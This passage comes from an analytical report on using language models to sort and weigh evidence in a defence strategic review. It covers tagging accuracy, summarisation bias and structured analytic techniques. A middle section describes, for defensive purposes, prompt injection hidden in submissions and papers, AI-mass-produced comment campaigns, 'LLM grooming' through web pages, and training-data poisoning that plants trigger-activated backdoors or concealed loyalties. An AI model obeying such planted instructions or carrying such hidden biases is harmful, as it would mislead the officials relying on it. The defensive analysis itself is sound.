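| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 |
| CAT, live use | Yes | 0.93 |
| CAT, blind test | No | 0.75 |

CAT scored much lower when people had tagged the responses without seeing its answers. The two CAT tests used different questions, and the team had upgraded the model for some of the live work, so anchoring may explain only part of the gap. Still, reviewers in the benefits test spent a median of 19 seconds on each response, which leaves little time to form an independent view.

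The Incubator for AI emphasises that Consult agreed with a reviewer more closely than two reviewers agreed with each other (0.816 compared with 0.710). The design made this result likely, because both reviewers started with Consult's tags and made their own corrections. Two people who edit the same draft separately usually each stay closer to the draft than to each other.

The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed water regulation in England and Wales, used Consult on its call for evidence. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison also favours Consult, but for a different reason: Consult had two chances to find a match, while the groups had one. The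 F1 scores in the same announcement are a fairer comparison and show a smaller gap. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other.

People disagree and make mistakes when sorting evidence. In an early test that DSIT describes, two policy advisers agreed on themes 62% of the time. They matched a senior adviser's answers 70% to 73% of the time, compared with 62% for the AI tool Consult. But the advisers skipped responses, misplaced labels or departed from the method in 29 of 1,200 cases, almost 2.5%, while Consult made no errors of that kind. Consult finished the task in three minutes, and the advisers took six hours.

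In CAT's blind test, the tool agreed with trained crowd workers about as well as they agreed with each other. In the one blind comparison with the department's own researchers, the two researchers agreed with each other more than CAT agreed with them. Their score on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.77, and CAT's was 0.60. The comparison covered only 50 responses, but a review team is likely to resemble the researchers more than the crowd workers.

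All of these tests are from 2025 or earlier, and newer models would probably score higher. Consult's errors in the benefits test were mostly missed themes, according to reviewers, who added 19,047 tags and removed 6,498. CAT's errors in its blind test were mostly wrong tags, with recall of 90% and precision of 71%. A review team should prefer wrong tags to missing ones, since a wrong tag wastes a reader's time but a missing one can hide a response altogether.

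### An argument in 80 of 8,000 responses

A tool can score well on average and still handle rare arguments poorly. If 8,000 responses contain 16,000 mentions of themes, it could miss all 80 mentions of one argument and lose only about half a percentage point of recall.

Suppose those 80 responses warn that the navy depends on a single foreign factory for an essential part. Suppose the theme is on the list, and the tool tags it with a recall of 70% and a precision of 90%. The tool finds 56 of the 80 responses and misses 24. Because one tag in ten is wrong, it tags about 62 responses (56 ÷ 0.9). An official who reads those 62 will find that about 56 of them are tagged correctly, and may reasonably conclude that the tool works well.

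The missing 24 are among the other 7,938 responses. If the team reads 150 of these at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − 24/7,938)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The check will find nothing nearly two times in three. To have a 95% chance of finding something, the team would have to read more than 900 responses, which would take about 17 hours at the average response length in the 2025 defence review.

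Missing 24 of the 80 responses about the factory may do little harm if ministers still hear about it from the other 56. It matters more if the 24 include one from the only respondent with documents to prove the point. The worst case is that the factory is never listed as a theme, so recall is zero and all 80 responses end up under "procurement" or "supply chains".

The Department for Transport gives its staff a calculator for deciding how many responses to read when they check CAT's themes. For 5,000 responses and 15 themes, it gives a starting sample of 120, assuming every main theme appears in at least 5% of responses. A sample of that size is sensible for main themes but almost useless for golden insights. If five people out of 25,600 make a point, 120 random responses have about a 2% chance of including one of them. The department reports 90% recall for golden insights in live use, but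 its reviewers started from CAT's own list, so they would rarely have come across a point that CAT had missed.

A targeted search makes much better use of the same reading time. Officials can take the factory's name and phrases such as "sole supplier" from the 56 correct responses and search the untagged ones for them. If the search returns 400 responses, including 20 of the missing 24, a random sample of 150 from those 400 will contain seven or eight of the missing responses on average. Search tools that match by meaning can also find responses that use other words.

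But people can only search for arguments they have thought of. Somebody has to read responses to find the others, and it is best to start with those from people who are likely to know something unusual. For example, the Independent Water Commission (2025) used Consult for open-text answers to its questionnaire, while its policy experts individually analysed the long responses that water companies, regulators and other organisations had sent in their own formats. If 300 of 8,000 responses to a defence review came from engineers, suppliers, serving officers and researchers, one person could read them in about six hours at the same average length, or in a few days if they were much longer.

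Officials choosing the 300 may favour organisations they already know. CAT has an optional setting that flags responses containing technical expertise or concrete proposals, which could bring in less familiar organisations. Given what happened in Scotland, the team should also read the responses the tool has marked as giving no reason.

CAT's developers tried to identify doubtful tags from the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers, but these were close to 100% every time, even when reviewers thought the answer was wrong. They suggest instead tagging each response several times and having people read those on which the results differ.

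### What summaries leave out

A model can tag every response correctly and still overgeneralise when it summarises them. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) describes a test of whether ten models left out the limits on a scientific text's conclusions when summarising it. In a defence review, "drones hit four of the six tanks in this exercise" might become "drones defeat tanks", which omits the numbers and conditions, so a reader cannot tell how far the claim applies.

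Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the texts they summarised, and three of them did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain a broad generalisation. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies did not solve the problem. Newer models may summarise better, but the loss of caution in Okumura's 2026 experiments suggests that summaries could still omit caveats.

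Language models can also underrepresent minority views when they summarise many opinions. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked respondents whether they thought their own view was a minority one. Every model's summaries represented these self-identified minority views less well than the others. On tariffs, the researchers attributed this to the small number of minority responses, which made them easy for a model to overlook. Some of this is unavoidable, since a short summary of 1,000 opinions has to leave most of them out. To stop common arguments from crowding out unusual ones, a team can ask for a separate list of the unusual ones, each with a quotation and any conditions the respondent attached.

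### Why frequency is a poor guide to importance

Makinson and colleagues call the ranking of themes "the key driver of policy recommendations", and judge that Consult's errors had a negligible effect on it. But the results for ranking were mixed. On the question they chose as an illustration, Consult and the reviewers ranked different themes first, and on other questions one theme moved by as many as five places.

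A ranking may be a fair basis for deciding how to regulate cosmetic clinics, where the public's preferences are part of the question. A strategic review also has to establish facts, such as whether the navy relies on one factory. The number of people who mention this does not affect whether it is true, and most people have no way of knowing. In the benefits test, the Incubator for AI left themes found in fewer than 5% of responses out of its ranking analysis because it judged that they would matter less to the overall interpretation. In a review with 8,000 responses to one question, that rule would exclude any argument made in fewer than 400 of them, including the warning about the factory.

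Counts also reflect who chose to respond. Campaigns organised about 96% of the 50,114 responses to the Water Commission. *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, a page from Canada's industry department (ISED), reports that 35% of participants in the government's October 2025 consultation on its AI strategy were in technology and cybersecurity. *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, by Scassa, describes a group of critics that boycotted the exercise because it considered the questions biased, and so sent no response for a tagging system to count.

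Important arguments may also come from only one kind of respondent. In American rulemaking, where agencies must answer significant public comments, *DOCKET* (2026) found that industry wrote mainly about cost, law firms about legal authority and unions about safety. No group raised every concern. If industry sends ten times as many responses as the unions, ranking concerns by the number of responses that mention them will push safety down the list even if every union raises it. *DOCKET* also found that models writing comments on behalf of these groups could not reproduce the range of concerns. Personal experience almost disappeared, making up 0.8% of the models' claims. A review team should not use a model to guess what absent groups would have said.

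How often a point is made matters for some questions. If hundreds of soldiers describe damp housing, the number is part of the evidence. Several independent reports of a fault are also more convincing than one. But reports from six engineers who have never met are better evidence than reports from 600 people repeating the same article.

A summary that leaves out the numbers can also hide disagreement. ISED's full report, *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy* (2026), says that four language models helped to sort more than 64,600 responses in the Canadian exercise. The department said that its system had a success rate of at least 90% but did not define success, and it presented the findings as sweeping statements without showing how common each view was, as BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* points out. The department did publish the full data,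 which allowed the news site to run its own keyword count. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* reports that the count revealed a divided public. A defence ministry could not publish everything it receives, but it could let a separate team within the ministry repeat the count.

A review team could record the strength of each argument separately from its frequency. Nesta, a British innovation charity, tried having a model give each document in its Policy Atlas tool a single score, but users could not tell what the score was based on. It now separates the type of evidence from the number. For the factory, an official might write that 80 respondents, including 12 suppliers, raised the problem, that one sent a copy of the contract, and that the frigate programme would stop if the factory closed. A minister would learn much more from this than from a list with "supply chains"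 in ninth place.

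## Guarding the evidence against deliberate manipulation

Several groups would gain from steering a strategic review. A foreign government might want Britain to doubt an ally or delay a new missile. An arms manufacturer wants the review to favour its products, and a campaign group wants ministers to think most people agree with it. Such groups tried to influence governments long before language models existed. If a model reads the evidence before the reviewers do, these groups can also tailor what they write to influence the model.

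People who want to manipulate the evidence in a review can do so at four points. The easiest is the call for evidence, since anyone can send in a response. They can also publish web pages for a model with a search tool to find, or plant text that developers will later collect as training data. The fourth point is the company that supplies the software, which may have other products to sell to the same ministry.

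### Instructions hidden in a response

Prompt injection is text in a document that a model treats as an instruction. When an official asks a model to list the arguments in a submitted response, the model receives the official's words and the respondent's words as one prompt. If the response contains text that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it.

As David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a language model has no built-in division between instructions and the material it reads. It only predicts what text should come next. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers solved by making the database treat outside text purely as data. David C thinks prompt injection may never be solved as completely, and warns that a language model may be unsuitable for work that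 cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

The closest real parallel is in academic publishing, where Nikkei Asia reported in July 2025 that researchers had hidden instructions in their papers in case a reviewer used AI to assess them. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 such papers. The instructions, invisible to human readers, told the model to praise the paper or recommend it. One author defended the practice as a way to catch reviewers who misused AI, but Lin points out that a fair trap would not need to benefit the person who set it. The true number may be higher, because authors could have removed the hidden text before posting their papers.

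Experiments have produced mixed results on how well planted instructions work. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), one raised a model's average rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35, to 7.21, and barely changed the strengths and weaknesses it listed. Lin cites another study in which manipulation raised scores from 5.34 to 7.99. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) reports that manipulation strongly affected most models' ratings but had almost no effect on a few models and little effect on summaries. A review team that asks a model to summarise responses therefore probably runs less risk than one that asks it which responses a senior person should read.

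*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a harder test, on models that can also use tools such as a web browser. In a public contest, 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. Contestants could see the model's whole conversation and adjust their attempts, whereas a respondent to a defence review gets no feedback. However, attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on others too, so the ministry's refusal in 2024 to name its tool would have given only limited protection.

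An attack can also degrade a model's work without achieving its aim. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, but only 8.4% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5. Even so, that model's score on its assigned task fell from 75% to 53%.

The sorting tool Consult looks for themes in batches of responses, so a hostile instruction in one response could change the themes the model proposes for the whole batch. According to DSIT, the software checks that each output has the expected structure. That check would stop the model from returning an essay instead of a list, but not from leaving a theme off the list. The risks in DSIT's May 2025 record include bias and unfamiliar jargon, but not hostile instructions or coordinated responses.

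### Guidance for respondents

Respondents may also openly tailor their submissions to the software. The Spectator's *Should the MoD be using AI for our defence strategy?* (2024) relayed suggestions that some contributors to the British defence review had emphasised words they thought the AI would pick up. The article named nobody and gave no examples, so this is little more than a rumour, but respondents do have an incentive to do this.

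On 5 December 2024 an MP asked whether the Ministry of Defence would redraft its guidance to respondents, including on executive summaries and bullet-pointed recommendations, now that AI would process their text. Pollard replied a week later that the ministry saw no need to. He said people had carried out the "vast majority" of the review and that AI played a supporting role.

New guidance would have come too late in any case, because the call for evidence had already closed. But the answer did not address whether format affects what the tool picks up. If it picks up an argument more reliably from a bullet point than from a long paragraph, respondents who know this have an advantage, however small the tool's role. The ministry could have checked by giving the tool the same argument in both forms. For the next review, it could tell respondents that software will process their responses, that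 the team will investigate any hidden text and, if a test confirms it, that format makes no difference.

### Mass-produced responses

Suppose 240 of 8,000 responses, or 3%, argue that Britain should cancel a missile programme. A campaign then sends 400 more that make the same argument:

(240 + 400) ÷ (8,000 + 400) ≈ 7.6%

The theme's share has more than doubled and now exceeds the 5% threshold below which the Incubator for AI left themes out of its ranking analysis.

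The effect is much larger if the campaign concentrates on one question. If 3% of the 350 or so responses to one proposition in the 2025 defence review had made the argument, another 400 responses making it would have raised its share to about 55%.

A campaign can be honest, as when 400 veterans each choose to send in the same letter. But one organisation can now fake a campaign by using a model to write 400 responses that differ in wording, length and tone, and sending them in the names of people who know nothing about it.

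Something like this may have happened in southern California in 2025, when the regional air quality agency proposed fees on gas heaters. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that more than 20,000 comments opposing the plan came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI help with writing messages. The agency normally gets only a handful of comments on an item. Its staff became suspicious and contacted about 175 of the senders, Planning Magazine reports. Only five replied, and three of them said they had not written to the agency.

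The agency's board rejected the plan by 7 votes to 5. Insiders told reporters that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue over any ban, and many opponents spoke at the meeting. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the comments were false, and it is unclear how much of the text AI wrote. The agency never reached a firm conclusion, and a review team with less time to investigate may not reach one either.

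Tech Policy Press' *Governments are using AI to draft legislation. What could possibly go wrong?* raises the possibility of foreign states flooding consultations in the same way. It gives no example of a state doing this, but a state could afford it as easily as a lobbying firm could.

### Web pages written for models

The best-known attempt to influence models through the web is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) put the number of sites at 150. They published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit organisation, concluded that the network was probably aimed mainly at AI rather than human readers, a tactic now known as "LLM grooming".

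Estimates of how often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's claims vary widely. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the monitoring company NewsGuard found leading chatbots repeating them in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found in April 2025 that only 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some caution. The paper criticises NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

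*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) tested 300 questions about the war in Ukraine and found links to Russian state sources in 18% of answers, but only two links to the Pravda network. Links to Russian state sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, compared with 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view.

The highest figure, also one of the most recent, comes from GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), in which Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. But some of those answers attributed the claim to Russia or cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about a fifth of all Claude's answers and a third of Mistral's.

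Most of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of questions. GDI, which tracks disinformation, deliberately chose "data voids", topics that mainstream news had barely covered. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) asked six chatbots about 15 recent falsehoods that NewsGuard had already investigated. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than search engines did. A member of the public asking about a famous bombing is fairly safe, but a review team is more likely to ask who owns a small maker of drone parts or whether a remote port can take heavy ships. A hostile state could easily publish most of the online material on such a subject.

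In *AI Manipulation*, Miller counts more than 50 companies that help clients get AI tools to find and cite their pages. An arms manufacturer could legally hire one to try to get its own pages cited in a strategic review.

### Corrupted training and concealed loyalties

Developers collect much of their training data from the public web, so an attacker can also try to change the model itself by planting documents there. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) showed that the number of planted documents matters far more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model),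 on data that included documents teaching the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred of these documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

A concealed loyalty would be much more dangerous than gibberish, which everyone would notice. A model might work normally until someone asked about one company's radar, and then play down its faults. Unlike an unintended leaning, such a loyalty would be deliberate, and whoever planted it would have tried to make it hard to find. Souly and colleagues did not try to create one, and teaching a model a subtle preference may take more than 250 documents. But they did train a model to obey harmful requests only when a trigger phrase was present, and they warn that ordinary tests can miss this kind of behaviour because the tests do not contain the trigger.

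There is better evidence that a government can shift a model's opinions without any trigger. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), further trained an open model on Chinese state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. In commercial models, human judges rated the Chinese answer more favourable than the English one in 75% of comparisons. The Chinese state may have written this material only for human readers, but the result gives any government a reason to write for models too.

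The problem may be worse in languages with little other text online. State media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). Analysts using a model to study a foreign country can ask each important question in both English and the local language, and check the original sources when the answers differ greatly.

A model's supplier controls the later stages of training and the standing instructions, so it can bias the model without planting documents on the web. Officials can look for favouritism by swapping company names in a prompt and checking, for example, whether the model finds fewer faults in the same radar when the supplier's name is on it. But this only detects favouritism that somebody thinks to test for.

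### What each defence leaves open

A closed system like the one in the 2025 defence review keeps a model away from web pages planted to mislead it and makes it hard for an attacker to extract documents through a hostile instruction. It does not block instructions inside submitted responses, because the review team loads those responses into the system. It also does not remove flaws introduced in training, and an official who looks up background on an ordinary chatbot can still enter a false claim into the system.

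The damage from a hostile instruction also depends on what else the model can access. David C recommends that a model processing an outsider's text have no more access than the outsider has. Under that rule, a review team would process public responses separately from the ministry's secret ones. Filters that block known phrases are much less useful, since an attacker can reword the instruction.

Checking provenance means establishing who wrote a response and where it came from. Asking respondents to confirm their identity before they send anything would work better than emailing them afterwards, as the California agency did. This would make false names harder to use. However, a real company can still hide an instruction to the language model in its response, and some serving soldiers may not respond if they have to give their names.

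Provenance checks on web pages have a different weakness, because a false claim can also appear on sites that pass the check. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, which cut the number of answers drawing on those sites from 30 out of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim did not clearly change. One likely reason is that other sites carry the same stories. Maristany de las Casas found ChatGPT citing an Azerbaijani website's repost of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT.

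Software that detects duplicates will catch 400 copies of one letter but may miss 400 versions that a model has reworded. Searching for similar meaning finds more of them, but also groups people who independently agree, such as six engineers who each report the same radar fault. The team should therefore have someone examine a suspicious cluster, including when the responses arrived and from which accounts, before discounting any of the responses.

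Reading a random sample of responses works better against a coordinated campaign than against a single hostile instruction. If 400 of 8,400 responses are coordinated, a sample of 150 will contain about seven of them, although each may look ordinary. If only one response contains a hostile instruction, the same sample has about a 2% chance of including it, and the reader may still miss the instruction if it is hidden on the page. Lin suggests comparing the text that software extracts from a document with the text visible in an image of it. This check can be run automatically on every response, but it would not catch an instruction written in visible text.

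None of these defences protects against a concealed loyalty in the model. Running another developer's model on the same responses may expose the loyalty, unless both models learned it from the same web pages.

A review team can at least measure how easily planted instructions change its own tool's output. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a method using 62 policy questions, in which researchers insert a single instruction among participants' opinions and count how often the model's statement of the group's view changes, for example from "disagree" to "agree". A team could do the same with copies of old consultation responses before the call for evidence opens, while it still has time to choose another tool.

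## Weighing explanations and options with structured techniques

Once a review team has sorted and checked its evidence, it has to decide which explanation fits best and which options follow. A neighbouring country may be enlarging a naval base because it plans to close a strait or because its old piers are worn out, and the two explanations would justify very different budgets. Intelligence agencies developed structured analytic techniques for judgments like this. American agencies began using them much more widely after wrongly concluding in 2002 that Iraq had active programmes for weapons of mass destruction.

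Whether a team should give this work to a language model depends partly on how well the techniques worked when people carried them out by hand.

### Four procedures

A key assumptions check starts from a conclusion the team already holds. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), a RAND report, describes a CIA paper that did this well. The CIA analysts listed four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. For each one, they set out the evidence for and against it, the gaps in what they knew, what would follow if it was wrong, and any signs that it had once been true but no longer was. They also recorded how confident they were, who disagreed, and how much the conclusion depended on each assumption. A defence review could do the same with the assumption that an ally will keep its bases open in a war.

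Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) compares several explanations of the same evidence. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, set it out in eight steps in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, where he called it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Analysts list every plausible explanation and all the relevant evidence, then draw a grid and mark whether each item is consistent with each explanation. They drop items that fit every explanation equally well, because those items can't help them choose between explanations.

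The analysts then rank the explanations by how much evidence counts against each one, and favour the one with the least. Heuer reasoned that most evidence fits several explanations, so a wrong one can have a lot of support, while a single solid contradiction may be enough to rule it out. Finally, they test how the ranking would change if a crucial piece of evidence were wrong, report the less likely explanations too, and list future events that would change their minds.

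In a premortem, a technique devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, the team tests a plan by imagining that it is 2035 and the plan has failed. Each member spends a few minutes alone writing down why, and then the group reads out the reasons and amends the plan. People often find it easier to explain a failure they have been told to assume than to say in a meeting that the plan looks weak.

In scenario work, analysts describe several futures and ask how each option would fare in them. They often choose two uncertain trends, such as America's commitment to Europe and the strength of Russia's economy, and combine a high and a low value of each to make four futures. They then list indicators, which are events that would show which future was arriving.

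### The standards behind them

American intelligence analysts have to meet Intelligence Community Directive 203, which requires their work to be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine standards of tradecraft, which McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, lists in full. Analysts must:

- describe the quality of their sources
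- explain their uncertainty
- separate information from assumptions and judgments
- analyse alternatives
- show why the work matters to its reader
- argue logically
- explain any change from earlier judgments
- make accurate judgments
- use visual information where it helps.

In Britain, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, based in the Cabinet Office, sets common analytic standards with similar aims. It also publishes a yardstick that ties words to probabilities, such as 55% to 75% for "likely".

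A key assumptions check helps analysts meet the third American standard, and ACH and scenarios help them meet the fourth. But only one of the nine standards requires accurate judgments, and an analyst can follow a procedure faithfully and still be wrong.

### What the tests found

Artner and colleagues read 63 American intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014 and found that only 18 clearly used a structured technique: six of 29 from the CIA, four of 14 from the National Intelligence Council, and eight of 20 in a mixed sample from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Those 18 generally considered a wider range of outcomes than the others, many of which assumed that present trends would continue.

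This is weak evidence that the techniques improve analysis. The reviewers knew which papers had used a technique, judged quality for themselves and did not check whether any forecast came true. The analysts also chose when to use the techniques, and in this sample they used them only for questions about the future. A paper built around scenarios will naturally contain more outcomes than other papers.

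*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a better test, a randomised trial with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. The organisation's trainers gave a randomly chosen half of the analysts a half-day course in ACH, and the researchers told this group to use it. The other half worked however they liked.

The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, and how common each fact was in each tribe. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability with new evidence, gives a 46% chance for the most likely tribe and 31% for the next.

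| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Identified all 12 items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well items separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested their conclusion against changed assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Scored the evidence consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
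| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

ACH made the analysts more thorough but no more accurate. With or without it, they did little better than the one in four expected from guessing. ACH has no step for considering each tribe's share of the population, which probably explains why so few of its users took those shares into account. Most users also ignored ACH's central rule, which is to rely solely on evidence against each tribe. Only five followed it, while 19 counted evidence both for and against, which Dhami and colleagues consider the better strategy because it uses more of the information.

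The trial was so small that it would usually have missed even a 20-point improvement in accuracy. The analysts were also fairly new, averaging 14 months in the job. Dhami and colleagues argue that a technique that doesn't help with a tidy puzzle is unlikely to help with a messy real problem. That seems right for scoring evidence. However, the puzzle supplied all four hypotheses, so it could not show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise have missed, which may be the main reason to use it in a strategic review.

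*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) separately examines the probabilities that the same 50 analysts gave for each tribe. ACH did not improve accuracy on this measure either, but the result comes from the same experiment and should not count as a second failure. Simple arithmetic helped much more. Analysts' probabilities often did not add up to 100%, so the researchers adjusted each set until it did and then averaged the sets, which together cut the average error by 61%. For example, simple rescaling would change an analyst's estimates of 50%, 40%, 20% and 10% to about 42%, 33%, 17% and 8%. A review team could adjust and average its own officials' estimates in a spreadsheet.

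Martha Whitesmith tested whether the Cabinet Office's version of ACH reduces confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits an existing view, and the tendency to give extra weight to information that comes first or last. In a scenario that drew on the real intelligence about Iraq's weapons, ACH produced no statistically significant reduction in either bias. The experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it does not rule out a modest benefit.

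In *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, Whitesmith also pooled earlier studies of order effects and found no compelling evidence that these biases affect intelligence work differently from other work. That makes it more reasonable to apply findings from ordinary psychology experiments to a review. The amount of information and the need to rely on memory probably influence how much order matters. A team that reads a long list of evidence from a model can guard against order effects by giving each official the list in a different order.

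Older tests of structured techniques had mixed results. Artner and colleagues describe a study from 2000 in which structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another. In a 2004 experiment, ACH reduced confirmation bias only among people without a professional background in intelligence.

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence*, offer two reasons why the techniques might fail. First, most biases have an opposite, so training that warns analysts only about overconfidence may push them into underconfidence. A study of more than 2,000 strategic forecasts found that Canadian intelligence analysts were already underconfident. Second, breaking a judgment into many small ones creates more chances for random error. A grid of 12 items and four hypotheses needs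 48 judgments, and the instructions for ACH don't define what makes an item "consistent" with a hypothesis.

A 2013 handbook from Britain's Ministry of Defence tells analysts to score how likely each item of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, and then add up the scores. Dhami and colleagues point out that this is a different method from Heuer's, although analysts who follow the handbook would believe they were applying ACH.

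Mandel co-wrote all three critical papers, so they are not fully independent of one another. But Whitesmith's separate experiment supports the same conclusion, and the evidence for ACH's accuracy is no stronger than the evidence against it.

### The defenders' case

Defenders of structured techniques mostly argue from how the techniques are supposed to work. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson said that a technique has "face validity" if it targets a known error in thinking and appears to succeed. In 2010 Heuer wrote that he would be inclined to ignore any experiment that did not reproduce exactly how agencies use ACH, and to trust common sense instead. In the British trial, the ACH users did several sensible things more often than their colleagues but were still wrong about as often, which shows why common sense isn't enough to judge the technique.

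Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that the techniques make analysts spell out their reasoning and examine alternatives systematically. A written record is useful to a colleague who wants to challenge a conclusion. But nine of the 25 ACH users in the trial reached conclusions that did not match their own grids, so a colleague who relied on those grids would have misunderstood the users' reasoning.

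The defence of scenarios is stronger. According to Artner and colleagues, Philip Tetlock ran two experiments in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and Pherson replied that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which one will happen. Strategic reviews need the same preparation, because officials must choose forces that will still be useful if their main forecast is wrong. The experiments are a good reason not to assign probabilities to scenarios just after writing them, particularly when a model can write twenty vivid ones in a minute.

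Many analysts avoid the techniques because they take too long. In a survey of 80 analysts at one American agency, one in three said they never used them. A language model saves most of that time, but ACH will still have the same weaknesses.

### Six items of evidence and three explanations

Suppose a review team wants to know why a neighbouring country is enlarging a naval base. Explanation A is that it plans to close a strait. B is that it is renewing old facilities. C is that it wants to alarm other countries before trade talks. The team has six items of evidence:

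1. An ally's intelligence report states that crews at the base have practised laying mines.
2. A newspaper reports the same mine-laying practice.
3. A think tank's paper describes it as well.
4. A shipping company has seen no unusual deliveries of fuel to the base.
5. The neighbour's state media has never mentioned the building work.
6. Old satellite images show that the work began long before anyone proposed trade talks.

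The mine-laying counts against B, because routine building work doesn't require it. The fourth item counts against A, because a country about to close a strait would stock up on fuel. The last two items count against C, since a country that wanted to alarm others would advertise the work and time it for the talks.

| Explanation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Items against | Separate sources against |
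|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: close the strait | fits | fits | fits | against | fits | fits | 1 | 1 |
| B: renew old facilities | against | against | against | fits | fits | fits | 3 | 1 |
| C: alarm others before talks | fits | fits | fits | fits | against | against | 2 | 2 |

(Heuer put the explanations in columns. This table has them in rows because, in an experiment with 161 students and staff at a British university, people who saw that layout were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence.)

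Counting the items against each puts A first, C second and B last. But the newspaper got its story from an official who had read the ally's report, and the think tank relied on the newspaper, so all three items come from one source. If the team counts that source once, B has one item against it and ties with A.

A model could easily miss this because the three texts have different publishers, dates and wording, and the newspaper does not name its source. The model would fill in every cell and add up the columns correctly, then tell the team that routine renewal was the least likely explanation. Ministers might then pay for minehunters they don't need. Human analysts make the same mistake, but one who has handled the ally's report may recognise it in the newspaper. If the team keeps secret reports away from the model that reads public material, which is a sensible defence against prompt injection,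 the model can't make the connection.

The tie is also misleading, because counting ignores how common each explanation is. Suppose that, in the past, seven bases were enlarged for routine reasons for every one enlarged before an attempt to close a strait. Suppose too that the ally's report is four times as likely to appear if A is true as if B is, and that the lack of fuel deliveries is three times as likely if B is true. The last two items are equally likely under both. Bayes' theorem then gives these odds of B against A:

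Source counted once: (7 × 3) : 4 = 21 : 4

Source counted three times: (7 × 3) : (4 × 4 × 4) = 21 : 64

In the first calculation, B is about five times as likely as A, while in the second, A is about three times as likely as B. These figures are invented, and a real team would struggle to agree on them, but with other figures too, each repetition of a source would multiply its weight.

The simplest protection is to add a column for each item's original source. Officials should fill it in before anyone scores the evidence, and merge items that share a source. If they can't trace an item, they can work out the ranking with and without it. They should also check how the ranking would change if the most important source were wrong. In this grid, nothing counts against B without the ally's report.

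### Giving the work to a model

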